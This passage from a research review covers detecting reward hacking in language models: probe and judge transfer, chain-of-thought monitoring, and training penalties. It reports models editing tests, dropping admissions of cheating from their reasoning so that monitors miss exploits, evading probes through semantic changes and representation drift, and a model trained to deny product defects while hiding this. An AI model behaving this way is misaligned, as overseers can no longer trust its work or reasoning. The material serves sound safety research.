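The table gives the AUC on each source before training and after training on the other five, averaged over three runs.

| Held-out source | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
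| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

Training helped on five of the six sources, but most of the average gain came from one source, Jozdien. In a related experiment, the test prompts were new but came from the same six sources as the training data, and the AUC was 0.997. That figure overstates how well the detector would work on a new source.

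The researchers don't explain the fall on School of Reward Hacks. Leaving out this source, the largest, gave the smallest training set, with 2,354 examples. But the Jozdien test had only 2,707 training examples and showed the largest improvement. Both sources contain style gaming and evaluation gaming, so sharing a category evidently doesn't guarantee transfer in both directions. Image detectors showed the same asymmetry between attacks. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate probabilities, again holding out School of Reward Hacks. AUC rose by 0.018, which was not statistically significant.

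On Matonski, AUC rose slightly, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 93% to 83%. Across the six sources, the trained model also made some of its errors with much greater confidence. A developer would need labelled examples from the new source to choose a new threshold.

Changing the response format removed all the benefit of training. The researchers trained one version of the model on free-form responses and another on multiple-choice questions.

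| | AUC on free-form responses | AUC on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Trained on free-form responses | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Trained on multiple-choice questions | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Each version was nearly perfect on the format it was trained on and no better than chance on the other. Training on multiple-choice questions even removed the model's initial ability to judge free-form responses. The formats also contain different behaviours (sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice questions), so format alone may not explain the failure.

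Transfer between types of exploit is similarly uneven in other studies. Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 on held-out exploits in the solution code but 0.76 to 0.82 on held-out test tampering. Beigi and colleagues found good transfer between sycophancy and padding but little transfer to or from code exploits.

### The same detector on a different model

A probe also has to keep working when the model whose activations it reads changes. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three open models on mixtures of School of Reward Hacks and ordinary instructions. They trained each monitor on activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on no reward-hacking data and one fine-tuned only on reward-hacking data. They then tested it on unseen versions with 5%, 10%, 50% and 90% reward-hacking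 data.

The monitor's F1, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the responses, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on the unseen mixtures and from 0.78 to 0.96 on the fully hack-trained versions, so the new mixtures caused little overall loss. The lowest score was for Llama trained with 5% reward-hacking data, where a monitor would be most useful as an early warning.

This is a mild test of transfer because every mixture lies between the two versions used in training, and all the reward-hacking data comes from one dataset. The training labels recorded which version of the model produced a response, not whether the response was an exploit. A monitor trained this way may detect that a model has learned to hack without detecting when it does so. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* supports this reading, since a high reward-hacking score in its experiments with agents did not necessarily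 mean that the agent was about to use an exploit.

Results from probes for harmful requests suggest that changing the model can hurt detection less than changing the dataset. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on a base model had a similar AUC on two models derived from it, in all four model families tested, although the activation direction they relied on had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

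Developers often have to train probes on another model's text because their own model rarely misbehaves. Kirch and colleagues studied this practice in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), which Jiang and colleagues cite as raising questions about how well such probes generalise when the agent changes.

### Models that move on to new exploits

Poor transfer between types of exploit would matter less if models used only the exploits they learned in training. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested this with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. The group fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types and tested them on the other 13.

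When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in less than 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, though both also showed some ability to replace functions with fakes, which neither had shown before.

EleutherAI had struggled to train Qwen models to reward hack through reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, succeeded with GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5. Both models learned to hack a varied set of coding environments, and the hacking generalized to environments with a different structure.

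A model can therefore learn a general tendency to look for exploits from the same examples that developers use to train a detector, while the detector learns only what those examples look like. How far this happens depends on the model, as the difference between Qwen and GPT-OSS shows. Reliably detecting known exploits doesn't ensure that the model will use only those.

### New sources and later generations

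Held-out sources are the best available substitute for exploits that do not exist yet, but some of the ways they differ from those future exploits make the test too hard. A new dataset usually brings new tasks, a new format and different labelling rules, whereas a policy in training keeps working on similar tasks with the same grader. A detector that does poorly on TRACE might therefore still recognise later exploits in the environment it was developed for.

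The test is too easy in other ways. Four of the six sources in *RH-Detect* consist of exploits that researchers asked a model to produce, and METR warns that prompted examples of misbehaviour are often obvious. A benchmark is also limited to exploits that someone has recognised and labelled, so it leaves out the ones that escaped notice, which are the most likely to survive in a policy's output.

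Most importantly, nobody selected the exploits in a new source for their ability to evade the detector, so a detector could do well on every held-out source and still lose nearly all its recall once a policy trains against it, as in the earlier worked example.

Predicting which exploits a policy will use next might allow a more realistic test. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* estimated how likely a model was to produce each type of exploit as training went on. Early estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend perfectly separated the types that later emerged from those that didn't. EleutherAI has not yet tested the method in actual reinforcement learning, where it expects the range of exploits to be less predictable.

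## Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer or take an action. Detectors work better when they can read this reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench*, a judge that saw only the actions missed more than half of the exploits. Developers could also penalise a model during training whenever it writes about cheating in its reasoning. The model might then cheat less, or it might cheat just as much and stop writing about it.

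### Why reasoning can reveal what actions hide

A function that always returns true could be a placeholder or a way to get past a test, and the code alone may not show which. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) gives an example from an OpenAI training run. The model wrote in its reasoning that the tests checked only one function and that a genuine solution would be hard, and it considered a way to "fudge" the result. It then made the function always return true.

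They attribute this openness to how such models learn. A model first learns to predict human text, where "let me try to skip some of the tests" is likely to be followed by skipping tests. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning tends to precede a rewarded action, so it will favour plain language about an exploit if that language helps the model carry it out.

A model's reasoning can help a detector even if it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer. It can fail to help because it leaves out information about the exploit, or because it contains the information in a form the detector can't use, such as French for a detector that handles only English. If a second detector succeeds on the same reasoning, the information was there, but if every detector fails, either problem could be the cause.

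### The judge outside the reward

Baker and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helped GPT-4o detect exploits in the training run where two exploits spread to nearly all the environments. The model being trained was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. It had to add features to existing code so that all the unit tests passed. One exploit ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards and check how many GPT-4o had flagged.

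| What GPT-4o read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The true precision is probably higher, because these figures count an alarm about any other exploit as false. The recall figures cover only two exploits that people had already noticed, so they don't measure detection of exploits that both the staff and the judge missed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

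The reward did not include the judge's scores, but staff did patch bugs that the judge revealed. Baker and colleagues point out that patching only those bugs could slightly favour exploits the judge misses, though they had found no evidence of this.

### The judge in the reward

For the next experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model in the same coding environments and made cheating easy to verify. The model could edit the tests and the testing software, although the prompt prohibited this. A response counted as cheating if it passed all the tests with the model's edits in place but failed at least one after the researchers reversed them. This check misses other exploits, such as writing the expected answers into the code, but editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

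Without a penalty, cheating rose steadily. GPT-4o, now reading only the reasoning, caught almost all of it by halfway through training. Its recall improved without any updates because the policy wrote about its cheating more and more openly. A frozen detector can become more accurate as the policy changes, as long as nothing rewards the policy for evading detection.

In a second run, a response was rewarded only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o did not flag the reasoning. This policy cheated less than the first one and wrote more genuine solutions throughout training. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and GPT-4o's recall fell to nearly zero. Typically, the policy discussed reasonable ways to fix the code and then edited a test so that it passed trivially.

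The model could earn full reward for the same exploit by changing only the text before it. Disguising the code might have stopped it from passing the tests, but an exploit this simple still worked when the reasoning before it was bland. Baker and colleagues expect complex exploits to be harder to hide, because the model may need to plan them in writing. They also note that such simple evasion would have been impossible if the judge could see the model's actions. The experiment therefore shows how quickly reasoning can lose its value as evidence, but not how well a detector with access to everything would have worked.

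The researchers also used GPT-4o to filter finished responses. For each problem, they drew up to 32 responses and kept the first one it accepted. Early in training, the penalised policy produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one with this filter, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted responses that cheated began to rise quickly for the penalised policy but stayed low for the unpenalised one. By midway through, however, the unpenalised policy often failed to produce any response that GPT-4o accepted in 32 attempts.

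### The case for leaving reasoning out of the reward

Baker and colleagues recommend against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning. Such pressure does help early in training, and a developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop before evasion set in. The developer would need that measure because the judge can't distinguish a policy that has stopped cheating from one that still cheats but no longer mentions it. However, a developer who had it would have little need for the judge.

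The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, gives a stricter version of the rule, under which developers should train only on the final output and never on the reasoning or the methods used to inspect it. Under this rule, the judge that reads the reasoning should stay a held-out detector.

This has drawbacks, which Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". Developers give up a signal that produced more genuine solutions throughout the penalised run, and their model may be somewhat weaker or more expensive to run. They have other reasons to put pressure on the reasoning. Users may want to read it, which means it must comply with content policies, and shorter reasoning costs less to produce. For the first problem, Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by another model and leaving the original unrestricted. They see no equally easy way to make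 up for the forgone savings or gains in ability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends that leading developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor reasoning, because it may be fragile.

### Losing the signal when only outputs are graded

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output, so rewarding a certain output can also change the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, credit this concern to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* by Drori, Marks and colleagues, which warns that supervising outputs alone can make the reasoning less informative. Hadida and colleagues found that obfuscation learned in this way can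 carry over to tasks the model was not trained on.

Yan and Hewitt tested whether a flawed reward could have the same effect when the reward included no detector. They trained two copies of each model on identical prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a flawed reward. A judge (GPT-5.6 Luna) then read the prompt, the intended task and the reasoning, but not the output.

They scored the judge with a measure used in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Here, it multiplies the share of responses the judge flagged from the copy trained on the flawed reward by the share it left unflagged from the other copy. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flags half of all responses at random scores 0.25. The table gives the range across three open models.

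| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Exploit rate, correct reward | Exploit rate, flawed reward | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.30–0.34 |
| Compare two equally good answers | Preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 |

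On average, the judge flagged only 18% of the exploits. Some answers were three times the length limit, although the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A weaker judge did only slightly worse on average, so most of the information the judge lacked was probably not in the reasoning.

These results seem to contradict Baker and colleagues' first run, in which the unpenalised policy became more open about cheating. The kind of exploit may explain the difference. A model is likely to plan before it edits a test, but writing longer answers or preferring one company's model can become a habit that needs no planning. The flawed rewards were also artificial, and a detector that saw the outputs could catch the longer answers by counting words.

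The judge's average score on that task was low even when the prompt did not directly conflict with the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the score fell further, from 0.32 to 0.23. In its reasoning, the model that did best listed many topics to cover, which hinted that the answer would be long.

OpenAI's system card for Astra, a recent model, also reports that its reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The change could have many causes. Baker and colleagues had predicted one possible cause, that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

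Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that requires no knowledge of the flaw. After a first training run, a language model compares responses with high and low rewards and writes eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then start training again and add the description to half of the prompts when the policy generates responses. They teach the policy to produce the same reasoning without the description.

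The judge's recall rose from 18% to 85%, and the models now sometimes wrote outright in their reasoning that the code should contain a bug. The average exploit rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly made exploits easier to see. It also caused false alarms on models trained with the correct reward, especially when those models compared answers. Yan and Hewitt did not use the judge in the reward, so they don't know whether recall would stay high if training penalised what the judge flagged.

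### Rewarding reasoning that informs

A judge used in the reward can favour reasoning that leads it to the right verdict, rather than reasoning that looks innocent. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to reveal when something added to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, had influenced them. One of their three methods uses rewards from language models that judge the reasoning and the answer separately. In the other two, the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra guidance on describing the influence. All three generally made the influence easier for judges to detect.

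It is hard to say how much easier, because a model might have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 60% of the time with the suggestion and 30% without it, and the judge flags 70% of these answers when the suggestion is present. Fu and colleagues prove bounds that put the judge's recall on answers the suggestion caused between 40% and 100%. In one of their tests, a score based on the upper bound rose by 12 points after training, while the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.

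Rewarding correct verdicts also requires correct labels, and a developer who had those for exploits could reward honest work directly. Mutual information offers a way to do without labels. It measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, first released in February, write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning and O for the output that follows it. The mutual information between reasoning and output, given the prompt, is

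I(O; Z | X) = E[log π(O | Z, X) − log π(O | X)].

The first term is the log-probability of the output given the reasoning that preceded it. The second uses the output's probability averaged over all the reasoning the policy might have written for that prompt. Suppose a policy produces an exploit half the time and an honest solution the other half. If the reasoning always determines which one follows, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If the reasoning only makes one of them 90% likely, it is 0.37, and if the policy writes the same reasoning before both, it is 0.

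With Y for the label "exploit" or "honest", Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve the best possible detector's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), compared with reading only the prompt. If I(Y; Z | X) is 0.02, for example, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. They also show that

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The last term is information about the output that is irrelevant to the label, such as which variable names the code will use. Training can increase the total by increasing only this term, so Fu and colleagues object that the method may reward irrelevant information. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a higher total does not guarantee a better detector.

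They estimate the quantity from the 16 responses that GRPO samples for each prompt. For each output, they compare its probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16 pieces of reasoning. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the others, the average is 0.097 and the estimate is log(0.8 / 0.097), or about 2.1. If its probability is 0.8 after each of the 16, the estimate is 0. They divide the estimate by the output's length, scale and cap the result, and add it to the reward.

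### Continued pressure from a fixed judge

The February paper tested this objective under continued pressure. A frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct monitored the policy's reasoning throughout training and raised the reward when it detected no sign of an exploit. The policies were also versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and each setting had three runs of 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

| Task and exploit | Judge in the reward | Judge and mutual information in the reward |
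|---|---|---|
| Python problems; code that passes only the visible tests | Less hacking for about 400 steps, then hacking that the judge misses | Hacking disappears during training |
| Difficult mathematics; any negative answer earns full reward | Hacking grows more slowly, and the judge misses more of it | Hacking never emerges |
| Translating theorems into formal language; an empty statement passes the check | Hacking grows more slowly, and the judge misses more of it | Less hacking, but it remains |

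In the mathematics and translation tasks, the judge became much less accurate even when it was not part of the reward, which supports Yan and Hewitt's finding. On the Python problems, replacing the judge with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results. But policies trained against one judge were not tested with the other, so this does not show that the reasoning would help a detector the policy was not trained against.

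The judge's accuracy stayed high on the first two tasks when mutual information was part of the reward. But accuracy is a poor measure of recall when exploits are rare, because most of the correct verdicts are then on honest responses. A separate model, GPT-5.4 mini, rated how fully the reasoning explained the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding mutual information raised the rating from 1.7 to 2.6 on the Python problems and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the translations. It hardly changed the rating in mathematics, where the policy that had learned to fool the judge already scored 3.3, so a high rating does not mean that the reasoning reveals exploits.

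On all three tasks, the policy could satisfy the judge and still earn the main reward by working honestly. A fourth experiment removed that option by requiring the policy to solve simple equations while its reasoning convinced the judge that it would get them wrong. With only these two rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model convinced the judge almost every time and still solved nearly 60% of the equations, compared with almost 100% when it was not rewarded for misleading the judge. It evaded the judge by leaving out some of the steps, which lowered its accuracy because it needed to write those steps down.

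Adding mutual information produced mixed results across five runs. One policy stopped misleading the judge, and three still misled it to some extent. The fifth wrote reasoning that the judge could not decode. It had the highest mutual information but failed at the equations. The formula uses the policy's own probabilities, so a private code counts as informative as long as the policy can read it. A 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy and still misled the judge 80% of the time. When the researchers warned the judge to expect missing steps, mutual information almost completely restored the judge's accuracy on that model.

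The policy could also try to game the new term. Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. Explicit attempts to exploit the grader rose from 0.1% to 0.9% of responses, but the estimated mutual information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064.

### Recovery after the pressure stops

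A follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), used mutual information to repair models whose reasoning had already become uninformative. The method caps the reward within each group of responses so that training concentrates on the less informative reasoning. It also limits how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which makes it harder for the model to give old words a new private meaning.

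They started with a policy that had learned to hack the Python problems and evade a judge, then trained it further without the judge or the task reward. They then tested it with a frozen judge that read only the policy's reasoning.

| | Exploits | Correct solutions | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After rewarding longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
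| After mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After mutual information without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Longer reasoning alone barely improved recall, even when it matched the full method's average length. In 1,000 responses, the judge would have missed about 851 exploits before recovery and 167 after the full method. Most of that improvement came from the policy hacking less often. With the lower hacking rate, the judge would have missed only 262 exploits even if its recall had stayed at 1.4%. The researchers also combined reasoning from one version of the policy with outputs from another, and found that the recovered policy mainly wrote reasoning that the original would already have followed with correct code.

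The method also worked when the damage did not come from a judge. A version of GPT-OSS-120B had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers and to obscure this in its reasoning. After recovery, the share of responses about defective products that denied the defect fell from 56% to 25%, and a judge's recall on the remaining deceptive responses rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. In another test, training for brevity had lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's rating of the reasoning on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Recovery restored 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

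Some of the gains extended to other kinds of detector. The researchers trained a model that had not been damaged first and tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Two detectors, a Qwen judge and a probe that read the model's activations, predicted from its partial reasoning whether the answer would be safe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75% for the judge and from 71% to 80% for the probe.

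None of these experiments kept a detector in the reward during recovery. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a policy that adapts to evade detection. Even after the full method, the judge missed 63% of the remaining exploits on the Python problems, so training with a renewed penalty could still reinforce many undetected exploits.

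## Penalising exploits with fixed probes and judges

Two studies from autumn 2026 used GRPO to train small Qwen3 models against frozen detectors that read the models' code or activations. Jiang and colleagues reported in October that a penalty based on a probe nearly eliminated cheating and that the probe stayed accurate. But in November, Wong and colleagues reported that most of their runs with a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking.

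### A penalty too small to deter

Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten seeds, giving ten training runs that differ mainly in the order of the problems. The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered without writing any reasoning first. They count a run as reward hacking if exploits come to outnumber correct solutions, or if the policy degenerates and solves less than half as many problems as it did before training.

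The first experiments in the coding environment, where a response can replace the grader's test function, used "naive" penalties. The detector was either the probe trained on unrelated examples of deception or Qwen3 235B as a judge, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest responses. A flagged response lost 3 points, the same amount a response earned for passing the tests. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. When tested with the loophole closed, policies trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and policies trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did worse than a policy trained without the loophole.

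This result does not require evasion, as the earlier comparison of expected rewards shows when it uses the real probe instead of a simulated detector. At the same solve rate of 35%, an exploit earns 1.95 points more than an honest attempt before any penalty. With a penalty of P points, it is ahead by

1.95 − P · (recall − false-positive rate).

The table applies this formula to the probe's accuracy before training, for the three penalties the researchers tried. A positive number means that cheating gets more reward than honest work.

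| False-positive rate intended | Actual recall | Actual false-positive rate | P = 1.5 | P = 3 | P = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.33 | 0.71 | −0.53 |
| 10% | 88% | 39.7% | 1.23 | 0.50 | −0.95 |

With a 3-point penalty, cheating yielded more reward than not cheating at every threshold, even for a policy that had learned nothing about the probe's weaknesses. This fits what Wong and colleagues observed when penalties were light or infrequent: the policy learned to hack without first learning to evade the detector.

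### Semantic evasion before representation drift

Evasion also occurred. To identify the kind, the researchers ran the probe on the same responses twice, using activations from the original model and then from the trained one. If exploits score low even with the original activations, the policy has moved to exploits that the probe misjudged from the start, which is semantic evasion. Representation drift is the score with the trained activations minus the score with the original ones. For example, a response that scores 0.7 with the original activations and 0.4 with the trained ones has a drift of −0.3.

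In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to hack through semantic evasion. Representation drift followed only once exploits were common, and reached −0.24 on average (95% interval −0.37 to −0.12). Someone who checked only at the end of training would find both and could wrongly conclude that drift had caused the hacking. Wong and colleagues note that the drift contradicts earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which a reward penalty alone had not caused it.

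The researchers had trained probes at five of the model's 36 layers but used only the layer 22 probe in the penalty, and the drift was mostly near that layer. Scores also fell somewhat at layer 18, but they did not change at layer 9 and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A probe at a distant layer might therefore have worked as a held-out detector for drift, though it would probably have missed many of the same exploits, since all five probes learned from the same examples.

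The cause of the drift is disputed. In an online discussion of the work, a researcher from a related project suggested that models trained on exploits stop representing them as deceptive, whether or not a probe monitors them. The researcher measured a drift of −0.17 in models trained without a probe. Fine-tuning a model on exploits that had evaded the probe was enough to produce a drift of −0.27, about the same as in the policy that wrote the exploits.

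But drift also occurred without any exploits to learn from. In one run with the most sensitive threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms. By step 400 it flagged almost nothing, and no hacking had appeared. However, its recall on stored exploits from other runs had dropped from 89% to 48%, which the policy's output would not have revealed. Penalising false alarms had trained the policy to lower its probe scores, and this also made the probe worse at recognising exploits.

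### What changed in the text

A judge's only input is text, so a policy can evade it only by writing differently. Wong and colleagues used a language model to list features of the responses and tested which ones were associated with the judge's mistakes. Comments admitting that the code was broken, inefficient or unfinished appeared in 42% of exploits in unmonitored runs but only 6% in runs with the judge's penalty. Of the features they report, this one was most strongly associated with the judge catching an exploit. Explanations after the code, which were associated with missed exploits, rose from 5% to 29%.

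These features account for only a small part of the judge's errors. The strongest correlation was 0.17 and many were about 0.03. Some changes were also the opposite of what we would expect from a policy evading the judge. For example, responses that began directly with code were harder for the judge, but they became rarer under its penalty.

The simulated detectors mentioned earlier have no such weaknesses to find. The researchers made them by flipping correct labels at random to give an accuracy of 90% or 70%. Both matched or outperformed real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, in preventing hacking and in how many problems the policy could solve afterwards. Developers can't build such a detector, because it requires the correct label for every response. But the results show that accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well a penalty will work, as the theory of patterned errors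 predicts.

### Probes trained on the same environment

Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on exploits from the coding environment itself, using responses from the first three unmonitored runs. Before they used it as a penalty, the probe had an AUC of 0.98 and a recall of 92%. They then applied the penalty in reruns of those three seeds and in runs with seven new seeds.

The probe suppressed hacking in both groups, with no outbreak in any of the three reruns. Drift was 0.00 in the reruns but −0.32 with the new seeds (interval −0.36 to −0.27), at least as large as with the probe trained on other tasks. With the new seeds, the policy had learned to lower the probe's scores even though it was cheating little. The researchers conclude that a probe has to match a particular run very closely to prevent evasion completely. This conclusion is tentative because there were only three reruns.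 Matching a probe this closely is also impractical, since a developer would first have to complete each run without protection.

### Judges the policy never trained against

More capable judges stayed accurate for longer. Before policy training, GLM 5.1 was about as accurate as Qwen3 235B, with the same recall of 67% and an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.82. But policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B, and GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

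The researchers then used three other judges as held-out detectors on the first three runs against Qwen3 235B. The table shows how much accuracy each judge lost.

| Judge | Role | Loss of accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | In the reward | 43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 34% | 19–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 30% | 12–48% |

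The other three judges had never scored the policy during training, yet they lost 70% to 79% as much accuracy as the judge it trained against. A developer who used one of them to check the run would have overestimated how well the penalty had worked. All four judges used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might not share these weaknesses.

### Stronger penalties and their side effects

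Strengthening the penalty reduced hacking. The researchers measured the penalty's relative strength by dividing the average penalty by the average of the other rewards during the first 20 steps. They varied this ratio by changing the size of the penalty, lowering the threshold, or making the penalty proportional to the detector's score instead of all-or-nothing. Runs with a higher ratio ended in hacking less often (correlation −0.65). In runs with probes, a higher ratio also went with more drift, though this correlation was weaker (−0.24).

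Under the most aggressive setting, a proportional penalty of up to 6 points, 40% of runs failed in a different way: the policy stopped trying to solve the problems and returned trivial or empty answers. If the detector flags an honest but wrong answer and subtracts 5 points, a useless one-line program that compiles and isn't flagged earns 5 points more than that answer, so training makes useless programs more common. The policies that collapsed against probes had an average drift of −0.62, about two and a half times the usual amount. Only 12 of 670 runs collapsed overall, and two of those had a different cause.

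### Screening

Screening avoids some of this pressure because GRPO reinforces responses that score above the average for their problem. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are wrong but compile, and the detector flags eight of them. With a 3-point penalty, the flagged answers get −2.5 and the others 0.5, for an average of −1. The update then reinforces the eight unflagged answers only because they weren't flagged, along with the activations that produced their low detector scores. With screening, the flagged answers are left out of the comparison. The remaining eight all have a reward of 0.5, so none is reinforced.

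In line with this, Wong and colleagues found no drift when they used probes for screening. Hacking still emerged through semantic evasion, and these policies learned from many exploits without drifting. This is evidence against the idea that learning from exploits is enough to cause drift, but it is not decisive, because exploits that passed the screen already had low scores and so had less room to fall. With judges, screening worked no better than a penalty.

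Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels covered only successful exploits, so the screen let through responses that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, as well as responses that replaced it and still failed. Training then made replacing the test function more common. A penalty would have made successful exploits score worse than other responses, whereas screening gave the policy no training signal against them. Labels that include attempts, like those of Jiang and colleagues, would have caught both kinds of response that the screen missed.

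### Improved designs in two other environments

The researchers applied their combined findings to medical advice and the short biographies. In the medical environment, patients' questions came with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer that agreed with a wrong suggestion earned half a point. The improved designs used easier problems, a lower threshold, and either a more capable judge or screening with the probe.

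| Environment and detector | Change in exploit rate compared with no detector |
|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice, judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | −86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both designs brought the exploit rate down to that of a model trained without the loophole. The probe was a weak detector, with an AUC of 0.65. Lowering its threshold raised recall from 18% to 75%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 10% to 48%. Even with that many false positives, the probe may have been good enough because a correct answer always earned more than an exploit. For the biographies, by contrast, the probe missed most of the new exploits, and invented details earned a higher reward than the shorter, more accurate biographies that the policy could otherwise write.

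With the improved judge, the policy stopped padding its biographies and nearly all exploits disappeared, but it was still much less accurate than it could have been. A biography counts as an exploit if fewer than 20% of its claims are correct and it scores above 0.7 for detail, so the drop in exploits overstates the improvement. On average, 32% of the claims were correct with the improved judge, compared with 11% with no detector and 49% when the reward had no loophole.

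In an earlier abstract, Wong and colleagues said that the improved designs reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, they claim only that some designs returned hacking to pre-training levels, and they say that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. They chose the thresholds in both environments with the help of labelled responses from those environments, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

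### The first version of the experiment

A preliminary version, posted online in December 2025, had better results for probes. None of its three runs with a probe penalty ended in hacking, although one of the three runs with a simulated detector that was 90% accurate did. Jiang and colleagues cite it as finding that a probe penalty nearly removes reward hacking.

The main probe in the December version was trained on exploits in the coding environment, while the one in the November version was trained on deception in other tasks. The December runs were also half as long, at 200 steps, with three per setting instead of ten. Hacking stayed low in both versions with the probe trained on the coding environment, but the November version also reports drift on new seeds. The results for screening with perfect labels changed more. In December, this screening left an exploit rate of only 0.9%, though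 the researchers had already noticed the rate slowly rising.

### A probe penalty that held up

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with read-only tests, allowing it up to three attempts at each problem. The prompt told the model to make the tests pass by any means and said that printing the expected outputs would count as success. With a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts were exploits. The researchers define an exploit by what the task's designer wants, so cheating counts as an exploit even though the prompt permitted it.

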